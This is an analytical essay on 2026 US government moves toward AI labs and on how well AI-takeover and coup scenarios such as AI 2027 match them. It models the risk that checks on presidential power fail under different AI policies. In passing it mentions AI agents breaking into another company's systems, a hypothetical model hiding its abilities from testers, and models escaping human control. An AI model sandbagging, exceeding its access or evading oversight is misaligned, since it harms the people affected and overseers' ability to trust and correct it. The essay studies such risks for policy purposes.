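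On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Michael, the official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part.

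The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and isn't meant to be a regulator. It has until about February 1, 2027 (120 days) to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other AI incidents and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

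On September 30, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Unlike the Force, the FTC can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. It can also take them to court for deceiving customers or competing unfairly.

Ferguson now leads an investigation of the labs while sitting on a task force that answers to the president, who can fire him at will. The investigation may be an honest attempt to protect the public, but it could also be used to punish a lab that had annoyed the White House, and the labs can't be sure which purpose it serves.

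The table compares these arrangements with the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. The entries combine the reported terms with ordinary American law.

| Body | Who appoints and removes its members | Did Congress give it authority? | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the Accord | Apparently each company | No | Nothing, beyond what the company agrees to show |
| Board committee under the Accord | Each company's board, which shareholders elect | No | Changes inside the company, if the board supports it |
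| Super Intelligence Force | The president | No, though most members run agencies that Congress created | Nothing itself, though members can use their own agencies' powers |
| Federal Trade Commission | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments but not removals | Yes, since 1914 | Documents and testimony, and changes in business practices if it wins its case |
| The president as guardrail | Voters, or Congress through impeachment | Yes, through the laws above, in addition to his constitutional powers | Whatever those laws allow and courts uphold |
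| Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | The White House and the company | No | The behavior of the most powerful AIs in the world |

At the White House meeting, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The votes in *AI 2027* imply a committee of the same size. Trump didn't name any members or explain what his committee would do, so size is the only similarity so far.

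### How close did the scenarios come?

The Anthropic dispute looks most like the start of Fisher's "The Prompt of Power", in which a lab gives in to a general's threats and removes its AI's ethical limits. But Anthropic refused and sued, and a judge gave it some protection. Anthropic was able to do this partly because the government was only one of its many customers.

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that the government would influence labs mainly through contracts. In the scenario, the White House imposes security rules on OpenBrain, a fictional company it favors, whereas the Pentagon actually wanted to remove restrictions from its contract with Anthropic. The scenario also dated the military's first contract with OpenBrain to late 2026, more than a year after the Pentagon's real agreement with Anthropic.

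The Super Intelligence Force partly resembles the Oversight Committee in Kastner's story about a company CEO. In that version, the President sets up the committee on his own authority, and it reports to him. Both bodies gave a few officials a central role without a vote in Congress. However, the Force includes no lab executives and controls no AI. The companies and the president signed the Accord together, but it gives them no joint control over anything.

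Congress was about as passive as *AI 2027* predicted. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees, so he sent them letters, but he didn't include what milder measures he had considered. The Accord and the Force came about without legislation. The Democratic majority that takes over in January could hold hearings on all of this, so Congress's passivity in 2026 is fairly weak evidence of how it will act in 2027, when most of the scenario takes place.

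The biggest difference from *AI 2027* is the role of the courts, which the scenario dismisses as too slow, deferential or uninformed. Lin blocked most of the government's actions in only 17 days. However, the D.C. Circuit was quite deferential, and the case was still unresolved after more than eight months. In *AI 2027*, the labs merge about nine months after OpenBrain briefs the White House. The judges also knew about the dispute only because it was public, while much of the story in *AI 2027* is classified.

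The scenario also leaves out how competition would affect a lab that refuses a president. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues recommend having several suppliers as a safeguard, but this also lets a president replace any lab that refuses him, unless they all refuse. Still, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

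### What a match is worth

Each of these matches is only weak evidence that a scenario is right about what comes next. Governments often use contracts to put pressure on suppliers, so a scenario that includes such pressure will often look prophetic. Suppose a scenario has a 10 percent chance of being broadly right, and contract pressure is 90 percent likely if it is right and 70 percent likely if it is wrong. Seeing the pressure then raises the scenario's chances only to 12.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but any event that was likely in either case will have a similarly small effect.

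A long scenario contains hundreds of details, so a reader who looks for parallels with real events will find some, such as the ten-member committee, and can easily forget the details that didn't match. Officials may also borrow ideas from the scenarios, since Vance has read *AI 2027* and now sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

Better evidence would be events that are unlikely in ordinary politics, such as the White House using the Defense Production Act to move computing power from one lab to another, or an appointed committee gaining authority over the models. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but didn't, and the Force was required to write a report.

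## Have these events changed what scenario authors assume, and does it matter?

In 2026 several scenario authors and lab leaders publicly worried about what a government could do with advanced AI, but they mostly blamed the technology rather than American politics since January 2025. Their assumptions about American politics matter most for plans that take a decade or more and for policies that give the president more control over AI.

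### What authors and lab leaders now say

In an interview that Epoch TV aired on September 24, 2026, Kokotajlo said that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country "one way or another". He warned that nationalizing the AI industry would move the power to the presidency, and "then you have to worry about that too". According to Burg and Jekielek's Epoch Times article on the interview, he would rather make the leading companies slow down and spend more of their resources on customers and medical research.

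Kokotajlo already had this worry when *AI 2027* came out, less than three months into Trump's second term. The scenario includes a president who plans to take control of the AIs by executive order. The reason he gives for the worry is that superintelligence would make anyone in charge of it enormously powerful, which would be just as true under a president who obeyed every court.

He has changed his mind about other political questions. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies before it makes a deal with China, but the reason he gives in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* is that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Lawfare reports in its announcement of the interview that he has also revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, but does not attribute the change to any political event.

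Davidson comes closest to citing political events. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, introducing *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of Davidson's Future of Life Institute interview, credits him with pointing to polarization, eroding norms and a stronger executive in the United States as trends that AI could amplify. But Davidson presents them as reasons to take coups seriously, and doesn't say that they raised his estimate. He also told 80,000 Hours that democracy has been "more the exception than the rule" in history, which would be a reason for concern in any decade.

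Dario Amodei of Anthropic has the most direct experience of a hostile government. In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give his technology to the government. He answered that "one single government could abuse this technology" as easily as a single company could, and suggested that several democracies govern it jointly in some way. By then Anthropic had been suing the Trump administration for six months, which very likely influenced him. But he doesn't mention the lawsuit or the United States in the exchange that the newsletter Obsolete quotes.

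Amodei said joint governance would be "the work of years", but he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Obsolete concludes that he treats democratic control as optional and something for later. In February Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but that legislatures were too slow to do this now. *AI 2027* also describes Congress as too slow in its February footnote. In November Amodei wrote that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes", which leaves open what a lab should do if a government stops being legitimate.

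### What the labs rehearse

Axios reported on October 9, 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs were also privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe caused a public revolt. The report, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water as the most likely trigger. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of possibilities and don't treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

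The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterms, which they did, and would then move fast to shut AI down. They expected an aging Congress to struggle with the subject and any slowdown to hurt an economy that depends on AI construction. They also expected freely downloadable models to stay in circulation whatever Washington decided. Much of their preparation is educating members of Congress. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, they want to reach lawmakers before anger shapes the legislation.

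These companies fear voters because they expect elections to still affect policy. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several AI chief executives had already told Axios in March that they were nervous about a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. They would have little reason to worry about one unless they expected that votes would count and Congress could pass laws that companies have to obey.

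Their expectation about Congress is reasonable. In September, when lab leaders asked for more oversight, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. But Boston 25 News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* also notes that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

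Axios doesn't mention an exercise in which the president uses the catastrophe to take over the labs. An attack on banks and power stations would give him a much better excuse than he had in the Anthropic dispute. In one vignette by Davidson and colleagues, a head of state fakes a cyberattack to claim emergency powers. The labs may rehearse a takeover privately. If they don't, they are preparing for an angry Congress but not for the president, who can act on the first night.

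### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of democracy

Forecasts of powerful AI and forecasts of American democracy are mostly made without reference to each other. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate is about what AI could do, and it would be the same if Congress were stronger.

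Bright Line Watch's political scientists, by contrast, leave out AI. Their forecasts for 2032 depend on who wins the 2028 election but not on AI progress, although Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Davidson's rough estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup covers both AI and democracy, but he didn't separate the chance that checks on power fail beforehand from the chance that AI overcomes checks that still work.

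### Why a long plan needs the constitution more

A simple sum can show how much the length of a plan matters. Let *h* be the chance that the United States loses effective checks on the president in any one year, given that it still had them at the start of that year. The chance that they survive one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that they survive *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of losing them at some point within *T* years is therefore

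1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

A yearly risk that a fast scenario could almost ignore becomes one of the main uncertainties in a slow one. Suppose *h*, the yearly chance that the checks fail, is 3 percent (an invented figure). If superintelligence arrives in two years, the chance that the checks fail first is 5.9 percent. If a plan delays it for 14 years, from 2026 to 2040, the chance is 34.7 percent. With *h* at 8 percent, the chance is 15.4 percent over two years and 68.9 percent over 14.

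A delay also requires institutional checks to work for longer. In *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts have a few months to influence events. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep inspecting data centers and rejecting unsafe models for more than a decade, through several presidents.

The calculation assumes the same risk every year, which is unrealistic because the risk probably depends heavily on who is president and which party controls Congress. If *h* were 8 percent for four years and 2 percent for the next ten, the chance of losing the checks within 14 years would be 41.5 percent, and more than a third of that risk would fall in the first two years. A fast scenario would then avoid less of the danger than the constant rate suggests.

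It is also hard to say when the checks have gone, so two forecasters could agree about every event and still disagree about *h*. Davidson told AXRP that people would normally call a process like Venezuela's an executive coup only near its end.

The formula also leaves out recovery, which changes the results much more. Let *r* be the yearly chance that a country that has lost its checks gets them back. If *p* is the chance that they are missing this year, the chance that they are missing next year is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*h*. The last two columns use an *r* of 20 percent, which means an average wait of five years for recovery.

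| Yearly chance of loss | Lost at some point within 2 years | Lost at some point within 14 years | Missing after 2 years, with recovery | Missing after 14 years, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9% | 34.7% | 5.3% | 12.7% |
| 8% | 15.4% | 68.9% | 13.8% | 28.3% |

If checks can recover after failing, a 14-year plan is only about twice as likely as a two-year plan to end without working checks, rather than four to six times as likely. Hungary and Poland give some reason to include recovery, though both took more than five years to vote out the governments responsible. But even if checks recover before the plan ends, a country could do lasting damage while they aren't working, for example by making its AI systems loyal only to the president.

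AI could change both *h* and *r*. A president with far better AI than his opponents could make the checks easier to remove, raising *h*, and much harder to restore, lowering *r*. If *r* fell to zero, the more alarming columns would apply again. If Congress, the states and the press all had good AI, *h* might fall instead. Plan A tries to bring this about by spreading AI widely, so one could fairly object to using the same *h* for Plan A and for a race.

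Delay can still be the right choice despite the higher political risk, because it also gives researchers time to make AI safe. Kokotajlo gives Plan A a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, and thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 50 percent and the two dangers are independent, then under the table's harshest figures (*h* at 8 percent and no recovery), Plan A lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 35 percentage points. It also raises the chance of losing the checks without such a catastrophe by about 51 points, from 7.7 to 58.6 percent.

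On those numbers, Plan A is still better unless losing the checks would be at least 70 percent as bad as an AI catastrophe. With *h* at 3 percent, it is better even if the two would be equally bad. Kokotajlo's 15 percent may already include some political disasters, in which case this comparison makes his plan look worse than it should. A supporter of delay can therefore be fairly pessimistic about American democracy, but the plan has to account for that risk.

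### Policies that depend on who can say no

The effects of several popular proposals would depend heavily on whether anyone can still restrain the president. The table gives inferences from the arguments so far, not findings from the proposals themselves.

| Policy | If Congress and the courts can restrain the president | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | Elected officials replace executives whom nobody elected | The president gains the labs' AI and removes them as a check |
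| Licensing | A lab has to show that its model is safe and can appeal a refusal | The president can refuse a license to a lab that annoys him |
| A single national project | Fewer labs race, and inspectors have one site to watch | No rival has AI good enough to expose or resist the president's |
| Whistleblower protection | A warning reaches somebody who will investigate | A warning reaches the president's allies and may identify the person who gave it |
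| A treaty with China | Congress can fund the inspections and question any breach | The president can ignore the treaty, or keep it and use the permitted AI against opponents |

Something close to licensing already exists without a licensing law. The White House has a voluntary review that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards. Forcing the models offline may have been a sound safety decision, but the administration was fighting Anthropic in court, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment when no statute sets the criteria.

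Companies have experienced these reviews differently. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the process "very productive" after the company announced a wide release of its GPT-5.6 model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" for the country and for developers, as Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports. A lab that depends on the White House's goodwill has an obvious reason to praise the process in public.

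Moving the reviews to an agency wouldn't necessarily make them more independent. CNN reported that the federal AI standards center deleted an announcement about testing after the White House said it conflicted with an order Trump planned to sign and asked for its removal. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress can't stop the president from firing the heads of a new licensing agency. It could still write the safety tests and deadlines into law and let a lab that was denied a license go to court, which would leave the president less room for favoritism as long as he obeyed the judges.

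Even Trump's opponents often propose giving his officials more power. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model escapes human control. Warner wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to an article posted by Lieu's office. Both are Democrats, and both agencies answer to the president. Their proposals make sense if a rogue model is the main danger and Congress can oversee the agencies. Otherwise, an administration that used Homeland Security agents to intimidate cities would be a poor choice to hold these powers.

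Representative Ro Khanna wants a binding treaty with China and international inspections, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Even healthy checks on presidential power do little to stop a president from ending a treaty. In December 1978 members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan on his own, and a year later the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. A law requiring inspections of American labs would be harder for a president to cancel than the treaty.

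### A test of the single national project

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project wrote while preparing Plan A, describes a method for finding this sort of weakness. It asks people to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. A proposal may turn out to depend on vague good intentions, a bad analogy or an actor who ignores his own incentives. The paper also tells writers to ask what happens if an assumption fails. One of its suggested questions is "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?", but it has no such question about the president.

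One reader objected on the AI Futures Project blog that the equilibrium test fails with someone like Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seemed to follow ego or whim. The authors' side replied that a plan may rely on an irrational president if it includes an argument that he will be irrational in the required way. Another reader wanted scenarios to state who can override whom, and who is supposed to comply "without enforcement". Stating this would be the most useful addition for testing a policy under different political conditions.

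The single national project is a good case because Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has designed one in detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She tries to make such a project safer if it happens, without arguing for or against it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or stop new training runs and any expansion of what the AI may do. Staff could call an emergency pause. Anyone could raise a safety concern through a representative who kept their name secret, and the law would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

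Suppose first that the checks work. In 2029 engineers at the project find that a new model has hidden some of its abilities. They report it to the board, the internal auditors and a separate risk team. The project's director wants to continue because China is close behind, but the board votes to stop. The President could probably fire the board, since its members hold executive power. But the Senate would have to confirm permanent replacements, a committee would call the dismissed experts to testify, and the House could cut off the money, so he accepts a four-month pause. The board has made the project safer, though mostly because Congress deterred the President from firing its members.

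Suppose now that Congress does what the President wants and he ignores court orders that matter to him. The engineers make the same discovery and the board votes the same way. The President dismisses the board that evening and appoints acting members, who approve the training run. Because the project is secret, the public hears nothing. One engineer uses the confidential channel, but its reports go to the new board and to officials the President chose. Only six people knew about the test, so hiding the engineer's name gives little protection. A month later the board lets the AI search tax and immigration records for "security risks", and the resulting list includes donors to the other party.

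The same safety features now help the President, because he can truthfully say that a board of experts approved everything. No competing lab can check the claim, especially if the government has used the Defense Production Act to monopolize the computing power for frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse says it is contested whether the government could do this. If there were several independent labs, the President could still threaten each of them, but at least one might refuse and sue, as Anthropic did.

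How much this weakens the proposal depends on how likely the checks are to fail. If the harm in the second story is four times as large as the benefit in the first, the project is worth having only if the chance of failure is below 20 percent. Under the earlier formula without recovery, that chance passes 20 percent after about seven years if *h* is 3 percent, and in less than three years if *h* is 8 percent. A short emergency project could therefore be a reasonable gamble in a country where a permanent one wouldn't be.

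The stories also suggest changes to the design of a national project. When the AI Futures Project tested its own plan, it found that a deal with China needed verification technology that didn't exist yet, so it moved that work earlier. A national project's outside checks should likewise exist before the labs merge. The law could send the board's votes automatically to the leaders of both parties in Congress and leave a second lab with enough computing power to audit the project's models. It could also end the project after three years unless both chambers voted to renew it. An obedient Congress would renew it anyway, but a president whose party had lost either chamber would have to persuade his opponents.
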